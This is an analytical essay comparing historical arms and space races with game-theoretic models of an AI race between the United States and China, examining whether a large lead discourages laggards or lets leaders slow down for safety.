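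These objections depended partly on the number of bombs. With 50, the United States could not have been confident of winning, and by the time it had several hundred, the Soviet Union had some too. The monopoly ended before the United States could turn it into a decisive advantage. Wrong forecasts of how long the monopoly would last probably mattered too, since a government that expects its lead to last until 1953 has no reason to take a desperate step in 1948. But arms alone do not explain the restraint, because the United States was far stronger in 1950 than in 1946 and its government still refused to start a war.

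#### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet test, the United States could either rely on its larger arsenal or build the hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb. The government's scientific advisers, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, met on 29 October 1949. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he later testified that they had agreed the United States should not take the initiative in an all-out programme, and he had signed an annex saying that such a weapon should never be produced. The advisers reasoned partly that the American lead allowed restraint, because the country's many atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union built and used a hydrogen bomb.

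Truman overruled them. According to an official who was there, he asked whether the Russians could build one and, when told they could, said the United States had no choice. He announced the decision on 31 January 1950, though scientists went on arguing about it, as Galison and Bernstein describe. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* quotes CIA historians who called the gap "a scant nine months". That comparison somewhat overstates Soviet progress, because the 1953 weapon used a more limited design and had about a twenty-fifth of the power of the American one. The Soviet Union first tested a design comparable to the American one in November 1955, three years after the United States.

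Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union slowed down after the American nuclear monopoly ended in 1949. The American stockpile grew from 170 weapons that year to 841 in 1952 and 18,638 in 1960, and peaked at 31,255 in 1967. The monopoly had been the United States' best chance to feel secure, and losing it made the country build weapons much faster.

### HMS Dreadnought

In December 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with ten heavy guns instead of the earlier four and turbines that made it about three knots faster. It made every existing battleship second-rate, including Britain's own. Britain had the most to lose because it had far more of the older ships than any other country. Germany had no ships of the new class yet, so Britain led by one.

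Admiral John Fisher, who pushed the design through, had good reason to build it anyway, because Japan and the United States were already planning similar ships. If Britain had waited, it could have lost its old advantage without gaining a new one. A leader that holds back a technology to protect its existing strength is relying on other countries to hold back too.

Germany saw an opportunity and laid down its first dreadnoughts in the summer of 1907. It completed one in October 1909, almost three years after Britain completed its first. A 1908 law raised Germany's building rate to four large warships a year until 1911. The British government feared that Germany would catch up and ordered eight in 1909 alone. British naval spending rose from about £31 million in 1907 to over £51 million in 1914.

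Germany then slowed its planned building to about two large ships a year from 1912. That year's naval law added only three battleships to the planned fleet, half as many as Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, head of the German navy office, had wanted. In March 1912 Winston Churchill, Britain's navy minister, announced that Britain would keep 60% more dreadnoughts than Germany and start building two for every extra one Germany added. In February 1913 Tirpitz said publicly that he could accept a ratio of 16 to 10. In August 1914 Britain had about 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service, and Germany had about 17.

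Britain had shown that it would outbuild Germany at any pace, so each new ship gained Germany very little. The first German dreadnoughts also cost about 50% more than the battleships before them, and the government struggled to raise taxes to pay for them. Meanwhile, the danger on land was growing as France and Russia rearmed, and in 1913 Germany enlarged its army by more than 100,000 men. The slowdown was not the result of an agreement, since a diplomatic attempt to limit the two fleets had failed in February 1912.

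The Anglo-German naval race is the best case for the discouragement effect, but Britain's advantage of 16 to 10 was far from the decisive lead the argument assumes. Germany gave up because it believed Britain would always restore the ratio, and because it could defend itself with an army. Britain achieved this by spending more rather than relaxing. The end of the naval race also did not bring peace, since the two countries were at war two years later.

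### The race to the Moon

The Soviet Union led the space race at first, launching the first satellite in October 1957 and putting the first person in space in April 1961. President Kennedy asked his advisers for a contest that the United States could win. Wernher von Braun, the engineer in charge of the country's large rockets, answered that it had an excellent chance of landing a crew on the Moon first, because the Soviet Union would need a rocket ten times as powerful as any it had. In May 1961 Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, a goal so distant that the Soviet head start hardly mattered.

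The Soviet government did not approve its own Moon landing programme until August 1964. Its N1 rocket failed in all four test launches, between February 1969 and November 1972. The second failure wrecked the launch pad on 3 July 1969, less than three weeks before American astronauts walked on the Moon.

Both sides then slowed down. The United States cancelled three planned Moon landings in 1970 and made its last in December 1972. NASA's share of federal spending had already fallen from over 4% in 1966 to about 2% by 1970, because NASA had paid for most of the hardware and the Vietnam War was competing for money. Further landings were also worth much less once the United States had won, since the point had been to get there first. In November 1962, Kennedy had told NASA's head in private that he was "not that interested in space" for its own sake, and that only the race with the Soviet Union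 justified the cost.

The Soviet Union took longer to give up. It kept working on the N1 until 1974, almost five years after the American landing, hoping for longer stays on the Moon. It publicly denied that it had ever tried to send people there, which reduced the embarrassment of losing. It had also turned to space stations, launching the first in April 1971, two years before the American one. The two countries went on competing in military satellites, stations and later shuttles after the Moon race ended.

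### Comparing the four

| | Finish line | Could the laggard catch up? | Could the leader use its lead in time? | Who slowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Germany, atomic bomb | A usable bomb before the end of the war | Not during the war | Yes, but against Japan | Germany, in 1942 |
| US and Soviet Union, atomic bomb | None | Yes, in four years | No | Neither |
| Britain and Germany, battleships | None | Yes in quality, no in numbers | It stayed ahead, but could not force Germany to disarm | Germany, from 1912 |
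| US and Soviet Union, Moon | A crewed landing | Only after the prize had gone | Yes, the landing itself was the prize | Both |

What the laggard stood to lose explains these outcomes better than the size of the lead does. The Soviet Union had no atomic bombs in 1948 and worked as fast as it could to build one, while Germany had well over half as many dreadnoughts as Britain when it gave up the naval race. Stalin did not believe his country could be safe without a bomb, but Germany could do without naval parity, and the Soviet Union without a man on the Moon. In the terms of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, enmity was high in the first case and lower in the other two.

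Mateusz calls the bomb and the space race the two clearest examples of one country's advance provoking its rival. The bomb fits well, but the space race fits only in part. Sputnik provoked the United States into a huge effort, whereas the Moon landing provoked nothing comparable from the Soviet Union. An achievement seems more likely to provoke a response when it threatens the rival and the rival can still do something about it.

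### How AI may differ

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) accept that the race to the Moon had a clear end but, like Prasad and Welch, see no such end in AI. If they are right, the atomic and naval races are better guides than the Moon race, even though the White House's 2025 AI plan compares AI to the space race. The atomic monopoly also shows that a state can be the only one with a revolutionary weapon for four years without gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

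Copying is also easier now. The Soviet Union needed four years, a network of spies and perhaps hundreds of thousands of workers to match the first American bomb. OpenAI released o1, the first widely known model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson point out that OpenAI had kept its methods secret, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked. Steury describes a similar benefit for Soviet physicists, who knew for certain after Hiroshima that a bomb was possible. Some technology is still hard to copy. Arbel and Tokson give the example of the machines that print the most advanced chips, where a lead has lasted for decades because it depends on factories and unwritten know-how. An AI lead that depends on chips may therefore last longer than one that depends on ideas.

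They also argue that o1 shifted the contest towards algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate despite having fewer chips. As with *Dreadnought*, a leader's breakthrough can make its own accumulated advantage less valuable and give the laggard a fresh start.

The most serious reason to doubt the historical comparison is that AI may come to do most AI research, whereas battleships and bombs could not design their successors. A small lead in AI could then grow quickly instead of shrinking. Arbel and Tokson doubt that this would last. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, and they think the country behind would soon be using AI to speed up its own research too. But much of their evidence on returns comes from research that people directed, so it does not establish how fast AI would progress without them. If AI sped up its own development enough,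 even a lead of months could matter more than the four-year lead the United States had in nuclear weapons after 1945.

AI is probably also harder to monitor than nuclear programmes. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear programmes need distinctive, visible facilities, while civilian and military AI often look the same. The CIA was wrong by almost four years about a nuclear programme, so a government trying to judge its lead in AI may do worse.

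Finally, second place is worth more in AI than it was in the race to the Moon. A second country to land there would have gained little, but a country that is behind in AI can still use it to write software, run factories and earn money. A state might give up on military superiority and keep developing AI for these purposes.

Four cases cannot establish how often a large lead ends a race. If the naval and Moon races count as having wound down, the result is two out of four. Even if the four races had been drawn at random, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 93%. The sample is also biased, because these races are famous partly for how hard both sides tried over many years. A country that gave up as soon as it saw how far behind it was would have left no race for historians to write about, so the best-known cases probably make laggards look more persistent than they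 are. The cases are also not independent, since the Soviet programme copied the American one, three of the four leaders are the same country, and the rockets of the space race came out of the nuclear arms race.

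## Does the country that is behind give up?

Economists have studied the discouragement effect mostly in patent races, where several companies pay for research but only the first to succeed earns the reward. Their models provide the strongest evidence that a competitor who falls behind will drop out, but the result depends on conditions that a race between states may not meet.

### Why a small lead can be enough

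*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) considers two equally able firms, one of which started slightly earlier. A firm's chance of making the discovery grows with the time it has already spent on research, and each firm can see how far the other has got. A firm working alone would expect a profit, but two firms that started together and never quit would both expect a loss.

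As an invented example, suppose the patent is worth 100, a year of research costs 15, and a firm's chance of success is 5% in its first year and rises by five percentage points each year. If both firms succeed in the same year, they split the reward. A firm working alone can expect to earn about 21, while two firms that start level and never quit can each expect to lose about 8. If one firm starts a year early and neither quits, then from the moment the second firm joins, the leader can expect to gain about 7 and the laggard to lose about 11. The leader will therefore stay in whatever the laggard does, and the laggard does best to quit at once, even though it would have a 41% chance of winning if it stayed in.

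A lead of a week would have the same effect. With a lead that small, both firms would expect a loss at first, so each might hope to scare the other off. But the leader will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. After that it will never quit, so the laggard will have to. Both firms can work this out in advance, so the laggard has no reason to spend money on reaching that point. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, where ε stands for an arbitrarily small head start.

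Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reach a similar result for two players who take turns to spend money on moving towards a finishing line. Each player can move only so far in one turn without spending more than the prize is worth to it. If only the leader can finish within that limit, the laggard cannot win, because the leader will finish on its next turn. They extend this reasoning to longer distances by working backwards from the line. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

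In this model, who wins depends on how close each player is to the finish line, how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. A player that values the prize much more than its rival does can therefore make the rival quit, even when the rival is closer to the finish line.

### What keeps a laggard in

The competitor that is behind drops out of these races because it has no chance of becoming the favourite. Fudenberg and colleagues show that either luck or secrecy can give it that chance.

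Research often comes in stages, and luck in one stage can put the laggard ahead. If firms must make a preliminary invention before they can start on the product itself, the less experienced firm may make it first. Its chance of winning then jumps above its rival's, and the former leader may be the one that quits. A laggard can therefore have good reason to compete until one firm completes the first stage, although for some combinations of costs and odds it still gives up at the start.

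In another version of the model, luck plays no part in research, but each firm learns of the other's progress only after a delay. In each period a firm can take one step, or sprint and take two at more than twice the cost. Suppose the prize is worth 20, one step costs 1 and a sprint costs 3. The leader is one step from the finish and the laggard is two steps away. If the leader always took a single step, the laggard would sprint and force a tie. If the leader always sprinted, the laggard would quit, and the leader would have paid for a sprint it didn't need. In equilibrium, both firms randomize. The leader sprints 70% of the time, and the laggard sprints 20% of the time and otherwise quits. A laggard two or more steps behind always quits, because one hidden sprint cannot close the gap.

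A smaller lead is enough to drive a rival out when the rival learns of it sooner. A leader that wants to discourage its rival should therefore let the rival see how far ahead it is. If ChinaTalk is right that American laboratories keep their best models in-house for months, those laboratories are hiding part of the lead that might discourage a Chinese competitor.

When research is uncertain, a competitor that falls behind often reduces its effort gradually instead of quitting at once. In the main model in *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader makes more effort than the laggard, and effort rises as the gap narrows. In this model, a laggard that fell further behind would cut its budget well before it left the race.

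Fierce competition can also discourage laggards. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues argue in *Competition and Innovation* (2005) that competition makes firms that are level innovate more, to escape each other, and makes firms that are behind innovate less. In their model, a laggard must catch up before it can lead, and the harder level firms compete, the less profit it earns by catching up. In their data on British companies, innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, which fits the model. This reason for giving up is weaker for a state, because catching up with a rival makes it more secure even if it earns no profit.

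### Why a state is harder to discourage

Unlike a company, which can quit a patent race and go into another business, a state that quits a race for military power still has to deal with the winner.

Suppose the laggard has a 10% chance of winning, staying in the race costs 1 unit, winning is worth 5, and losing does it no harm. Staying in brings an expected gain of 0.5 for a cost of 1, so the laggard quits. Now suppose a rival's victory would do it 15 units of harm. Winning is then 20 units better than losing, so a 10% chance of winning is worth 2, and the laggard stays. Its expected payoff is −14 if it stays and −15 if it quits. It would quit only if its chance of winning fell below 5%.

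This calculation treats the 10% as fixed, but the leader can change it. In the model with hidden progress, a more valuable patent does not bring back a firm that is two steps behind, because the leader also values the patent more and fights harder for it. High stakes keep a laggard in the race only if the leader cannot remove its chance of success, or if the laggard wants the prize more than the leader does. Two of the earlier races fit this. Britain wanted naval superiority more than Germany did and could prevent Germany from reaching parity. In the nuclear race, the United States could not make it harder for the Soviet Union to build its first atomic bomb by building more of its own.

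Coming second also pays better in AI than in a patent race, where the loser gets nothing. Suppose the laggard's AI costs 1 and sales cover 0.6 of that. The net cost is 0.4, so a 10% chance of a prize of 5, worth 0.5 on average, is enough reason to continue. Copying the leader lowers the cost further, but copying alone can't put the laggard ahead. A laggard that only copies should therefore drop out if only first place counts, but it can continue as long as second place is worth having.

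*Cooperating against Catastrophe* analyses an extreme case in which development costs nothing. A firm's profits rise with its own capability, while the risk of disaster depends only on the capability of the leading firm. The trailing firm can therefore advance without adding to the danger, as long as it stays behind. It races at full speed in both equilibria the paper studies, one in which both firms always race and one in which the leader may pause. Real laboratories spend heavily on chips and electricity, but the model fits them better the closer their sales come to covering these costs.

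Fear of a disaster can make a laggard quit even when its distance behind the leader would not. In the example above, suppose that staying in the race also brought a 5% chance of a disaster that left the laggard with a payoff of −50. Staying would then be worth −15.85 and quitting −15, so the laggard would quit. This assumes that the danger goes away when the laggard stops. If the leader takes the same risk anyway, the laggard avoids much less by quitting.

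### When a laggard cuts corners

A country that is behind can gamble on using the technology it already has instead of quitting or trying to catch up. In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states racing to deploy a technology that could harm both.

Each state's knowledge of the technology is at level 1, 2 or 3. In every period, the state has a fixed chance of moving up a level, and it chooses whether to wait or to deploy. A state at level 2 can deploy the most powerful version it can build, or a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. At level 3 the technology is safe and certain to work. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, where *e* is the enmity between them, and a disaster gives both −1. Enmity is always below 1, so both states would rather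 lose than suffer a disaster.

Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. The laggard can wait or deploy at the limit of its knowledge. For simplicity, assume that waiting means certain defeat, which is worth −*e*. Deploying gives the laggard a 30% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise it loses. Deploying is therefore worth −0.1 − 0.6*e*, which is better than −*e* whenever enmity is above 0.25. If the chance of winning is only 5%, enmity has to exceed 0.67, and if it is 1%, 0.91. A laggard therefore gambles if it is hostile enough and its technology is good enough to give it a real chance of winning.

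Once the country that was behind catches up at level 2, it can deploy the weaker version with a level of knowledge to spare, which is much safer. In one of the draft's illustrations, the chance of causing a disaster is 11% for an attempt at the limit of a state's knowledge and 1% for an attempt one level below it. The country also has more to gain by waiting than before, since it now has an even chance of reaching the safe version first.

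If two evenly matched rivals both wait, each has an expected payoff of −*e*/2, where *e* is enmity, because each loses half the time. Deploying the weaker version early is worth the risk only if enmity multiplied by the chance that the attempt ends the race is more than twice the chance that it causes a disaster. If an attempt has a 12% chance of ending the race, including a 1% chance of disaster, both states can wait for the safe version as long as enmity is no higher than about 0.17.

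The shared danger can therefore fall when a capable and hostile laggard catches up, because it no longer needs to deploy something it barely understands. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard holds back while it is behind and deploys once it is level, so catching up makes the race more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind accept defeat, and those who are level don't want to risk disqualification, but a runner slightly too far back to win honestly may cut a corner. A leader who expects the laggard to take such a risk may also deploy early, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

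If this is right, a growing lead need not make a race steadily safer. The danger may be greatest when the laggard is clearly behind but could still change the outcome, and a Chinese laboratory four to nine months behind seems closer to that position than to a hopeless one. ChinaTalk's claim that Chinese developers rush to release their AI models would fit this pattern. But a company that is behind also has ordinary commercial reasons to release quickly, and releasing a chatbot is very different from deployment in the theoretical model, which is an attempt to gain a strategic advantage.

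The game ends with the first success, so a state can neither recover from defeat nor profit from second place. Research costs nothing and proceeds at a fixed rate, so a laggard saves nothing by leaving. Even a laggard that never deploys early keeps learning. The model therefore explains when a laggard takes risks, but not when it gives up. Stafford and colleagues expect that if the laggard could leave, effort and corner-cutting would peak around the time it was about to. They also doubt that the cost of research alone would often push a state into desperate action. They find it hard to name a historical case in which research, as opposed to building weapons and maintaining armies, cost a state more than it could afford.

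The results for capable and weak laggards still hold if a disaster harms only the state that causes it, or if more than two states take part. They change little if no version is completely safe. All the figures describe the equilibrium with the least risk, so rivals who fail to coordinate on it would face more danger than these figures indicate.

### When rivals misjudge each other

Stafford and colleagues assume that each state knows exactly how advanced the other is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, each state starts with some research capability and gives up part of it for safety. The remainder is the state's performance, and the state with the higher performance is more likely to win.

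The leader's chance of winning depends on a parameter called decisiveness. A state that leads by half a unit of performance has a 62% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a chance of over 99% when it is 10. When decisiveness is low, a state gains little by cutting corners on safety, and the state that is behind may win by luck. When it is high, a tiny improvement in performance can settle the race, so both states have a strong reason to sacrifice safety for it.

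If each state knows only its own capability, a strong state assumes that it is probably ahead and takes more care, while a weak one assumes that it is probably behind and takes less. If both capabilities are public, states compete less when they are far apart and cut safety drastically when they are close. Making capabilities public reduces the overall risk when decisiveness is low, but can increase it when decisiveness and enmity are both high, because close races then become so dangerous. In an example in the 2023 working version, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness begins to increase the risk at a decisiveness of about 6.

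Accurate information about the gap should therefore discourage a state that is far behind and spur on one that is just behind. A state that wrongly believes it is close behind will keep racing for no good reason, and a leader that wrongly believes it is behind may do the same.

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is their example of a leader that wrongly believed it was behind. The US Air Force thought that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and might have hundreds by 1959. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by claiming that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States hurried to build its own, and by 1961 it had learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The mistake clearly mattered, but it can't explain the whole buildup, because the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965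 and built most of them after learning that it was ahead by ten to one.

The launch of the first satellite fits the prediction about close rivals better. The US government knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and did not make the speed of its own programme a high priority. After Sputnik's launch made the gap public, the United States sped up and launched its own satellite within four months. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons programme secret from 1971. It assembled its first weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race, since its rivals did not know they had fallen behind. Secrecy may not be the only reason, because few of South Africa's neighbours could have built a bomb anyway.

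Some countries also stayed out of the nuclear arms race. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build a bomb but did not. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the gap between such countries and the nuclear powers was wide and publicly known, which made a race pointless. North Korea was also far behind, but it was hostile enough to build a bomb anyway. Countries had other reasons to stay out, too. Those that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty got help with civilian nuclear technology, and pursuing a bomb risked severe retaliation. Most of the countries that stayed out also had no nuclear-armed enemy whose victory they feared. A country that is behind in a security race can be persuaded to give up, but it helps if it gets something in return and feels reasonably safe.

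### What China did in 2026

Chinese developers kept releasing new models after American advances such as Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* lists DeepSeek's V4 in April, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in June, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and a preview of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max in July, and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in August. If the discouragement effect were strong at the current distance, these developers should have cut back.

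The releases show that four leading Chinese developers stayed in the race, but not that Mythos made them try harder. A large model takes months to develop, so DeepSeek must have begun V4 well before April, and Zhipu had probably begun GLM-5.2 by then too. Evidence of a response to Mythos would be a change in what companies spent on training, how many chips they ordered or what the government told them to do.

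China's leaders have publicly called for faster AI development and technological self-reliance. They have also called for controlling AI's risks and creating a global framework to govern it. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article warning that hostile forces could use AI to threaten China's political system and ideology, spread rumours with faked audio and video, and attack its computer networks. He named Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of AI that makes it easier to find weaknesses in software and use them in attacks.

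Of these statements, Chen's article comes closest to a direct reaction to American progress, though it concerns American models in general and not Mythos in particular. He described a threat, which in the calculation above adds to the loss that China would avoid by staying in the race. A government that sees its rival's AI as a threat is less likely to give up when the rival improves. But a security minister has his own reasons to stress threats, and his article does not commit the government to any spending.

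The United States and China dispute how some Chinese companies have responded to the American lead. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that Chinese developers had used "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation to extract capabilities from American models. Anthropic also accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing some of their own users' requests on to Claude. The Chinese government rejected the distillation claims as unfounded, said that many AI companies use the technique, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. If the American claims are true, these companies have responded to the American lead by drawing on American models.

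Outside experts disagree more about what matters than about the facts. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls the American lead "narrow and fragile". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute describes the distillation claims as contested, but thinks the United States, after years of concentrating on chips, may now have to treat the output of its models as a form of technology transfer. Both remarks are about the strength of the American position and are not evidence of what the Chinese government intends.

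A slowdown in Chinese releases would not necessarily mean discouragement either. Zhipu's alleged delays in the autumn, for example, would reflect a chip shortage rather than a loss of interest. Conversely, Chinese companies could keep releasing good models for commercial reasons after their government had privately given up hope of reaching superintelligence first.

China was also only four to nine months behind in 2026. Patent-race models predict hard competition between rivals that are close, especially when they can hide their progress and learn from each other. China's persistence fits that prediction, and it is weak evidence of what China would do if it were several years behind.

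## Does a large lead give the leader reason to slow down?

A leader that is certain to win has no reason to hurry, but its certainty may depend on continuing to hurry. In formal models, a leader has reason to slow down if its lead is larger than the ground the laggard could gain by cutting corners, and if losing would not be much worse than winning. Most of these models treat the leading country as a single competitor, but its developers also compete with each other, and a wider lead over a foreign country does little to reduce that competition.

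### How much caution a lead allows

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to that team, where *e* is enmity. The leader can stay ahead with a safety level of at most Δ/*e*, where Δ is the capability gap, or with full safety if the gap is larger than *e*.

Suppose the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the laggard could overtake by cutting its own to just under 0.3. Winning this way would be worth almost 0.3 to the laggard, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the laggard would overtake. If the leader chose 0.4 instead, overtaking would be worth just under 0.2 and letting the leader win would be worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the laggard would not gain by overtaking. The leader therefore chooses 0.4, the highest safety level that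 keeps the laggard from overtaking, and wins with a 60% chance of disaster.

A larger lead makes the leader more careful, up to a point. With an enmity of 0.5, each 0.1 increase in the capability gap cuts the risk of disaster by 20 percentage points. At a gap of 0.5, the leader can take every precaution, and widening the gap further has no effect.

Leads of that size are uncommon in the model. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, the gap between two teams reaches 0.5 in only a quarter of races, and their formula gives an average disaster risk of 42%. With five teams, the gap between the best two reaches 0.5 in only 3% of races, and the average risk is 67%. If μ is 2, capability matters more relative to cutting corners, so the average risk with two teams falls to 23%.

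A leader also has to know that it is ahead. In one case, there are two teams, and μ and enmity are both 1. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If they learn the gap in capability, the leader's safety level equals the gap. The leader is then more careful in the quarter of races where the gap is above 0.5 and less careful in the rest, and the average risk rises from 50% to 67%.

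Lower stakes can have the same effect as a larger lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to this model a promise, made by all the developers before anyone has won, to give part of any enormous profit to good causes. Suppose they promise half, and each of them values a unit given to these causes at 0.8 of a unit it keeps. Losing is then less bad for the laggard, and with a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.72. The promise reduces the value of the prize to the leader by a tenth, but the lower risk of disaster more than makes up for this, and its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.65.

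A promise to share the gains from winning has to be credible. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The problem is worse between states, since no court could make a country with superintelligence share its gains.

### When the leader can only race or pause

The leader in this model can adjust its safety level in small steps and always wins. Governments usually choose between broader options, and even a clear leader can lose through bad luck. Roussel and colleagues account for both coarser choices and luck in their May 2026 preprint.

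In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Pausing means developing slowly and safely, so a state that pauses can still win. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, and a state that wins after pausing has no such risk. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control, both states lose *C*.

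If both states race or both pause, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the capability gap. A state that races while the other pauses gains an advantage equivalent to 0.15 of capability. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how much luck affects which one.

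Suppose that σ is 0.1, *W* is 1 and *C* is 2, so that losing control is three times as far below winning as defeat is. This is the same as an enmity of one third in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. If the two states are level, each has these expected payoffs:

| | The other state pauses | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| **Race** | 0.45 | 0.13 |

Each state does better by matching the other's choice to pause or race, so a mutual pause and a mutual race are both equilibria. Which one occurs depends on trust. A state level with its rival will join a pause if *C* is above 1.59, but will pause alone only if *C* is above 8.86.

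Now suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| **Leader races** | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

The leader now does better by pausing, whether or not the laggard races. Even if the laggard races, it closes only 0.15 of the 0.2 gap, so the leader is still more likely to win. But the laggard does better by racing, whether the leader pauses or races. Racing against a leader that pauses raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, which outweighs the added danger. In the only equilibrium, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

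Each state changes its mind at a certain cost of losing control:

| | Level states | Leader, 0.2 ahead | Laggard, 0.2 behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses if its rival pauses | *C* above 1.59 | Always | *C* above 3.56 |
| Pauses even if its rival races | *C* above 8.86 | *C* above 1.35 | *C* above 16.4 |

The larger gap gives the leader a reason to slow down, but it also rules out a mutual pause. The chance of losing control is now about 6%, compared with 15% if both countries race and zero if both pause. Whether the larger gap makes the world safer therefore depends on whether two equal countries would have raced or paused.

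With these values, a small lead is worse than either no lead or a large one. Once the gap exceeds about 0.03, the laggard has too much to gain from racing and won't join a pause. The leader won't pause alone until the gap reaches about 0.17, so between these two values both states race. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Preemption, one of four "worlds" they name. In the others, both outcomes are possible (Trust), the leader pauses while the laggard races (Subversion), or both states pause (Safe Harmony).

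When *C* is 2, the laggard never chooses to pause, however far behind it is, because the only downside of racing in this model is the shared risk. But its effort matters less as the gap grows. At a gap of 0.5, it has only a 3% chance of winning if it races while the leader pauses. If research were expensive, such a laggard would probably quit, for the reasons given in patent-race models.

The one-sided race also depends on the stakes and on luck. If the winner's advantage were 0.65 instead of 1, a laggard 0.2 behind would prefer to pause as long as the leader did. The same is true if luck matters more (σ = 0.2 instead of 0.1), because racing then improves the laggard's chances less. In both cases a mutual pause becomes the only equilibrium, whereas evenly matched states with the same values could still end up racing. When the laggard has less to fear from defeat, a large lead ends the race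 because the leader's decision to pause no longer depends on trust.

Much therefore depends on how bad governments think a loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see it as worse. They cite warnings by leading researchers, polls in which most Americans oppose building superintelligence until it is safe, President Biden's 2023 order that developers share safety test results, and the AI safety institutes founded by several countries. This is weak evidence of what a government would sacrifice to avoid the danger, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The model also measures *C* relative to the value of winning, so a government that becomes more afraid of both disaster and its rival may be no more willing to pause.

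Roussel and colleagues assume that the race stops as soon as one state succeeds, but they acknowledge that in reality the loser might go on to build its own superintelligence. If the loser did so with the same 15% risk, and the winner did not prevent it, a safe win would be worth 0.55 to the leader instead of 1. The leader's caution would then protect it only from its own mistakes. The model also has a single round of decisions, so it leaves out what happens after the leader pauses.

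### How much of the hurry comes from abroad?

A large lead over a foreign rival can slow the leader down only if that rival is why it is hurrying. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories in one country with no foreign rival, and they still race.

In this scenario, AI needs 18 months at full speed to get from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists. Each of the three laboratories decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three, and the one that wins commercial leadership gets a prize. Arriving a year earlier than a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating that rival by 2.5.

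One more month of delay reduces a laboratory's expected payoff by 0.25% through impatience, because the payoff comes later, and by another 2.5% through a poorer chance of winning the prize. The laboratory will therefore accept the delay only if its own benefit is at least 2.75%. The delay makes all three laboratories safer, but the one that slows down counts only its own third of the benefit, so the total benefit must be at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

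Of this 8.3%, impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points, the shared hazard for 0.5 and the contest for the prize for 7.5. If a common rule slowed all three laboratories equally, none would lose its place in the contest and all the safety benefits would count. A month's delay would then be worth accepting for a benefit of only 0.25%. The effects on speed and risk are very large:

| | Computing power spent on capability | Months needed | Chance of catastrophe |
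|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Contest, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

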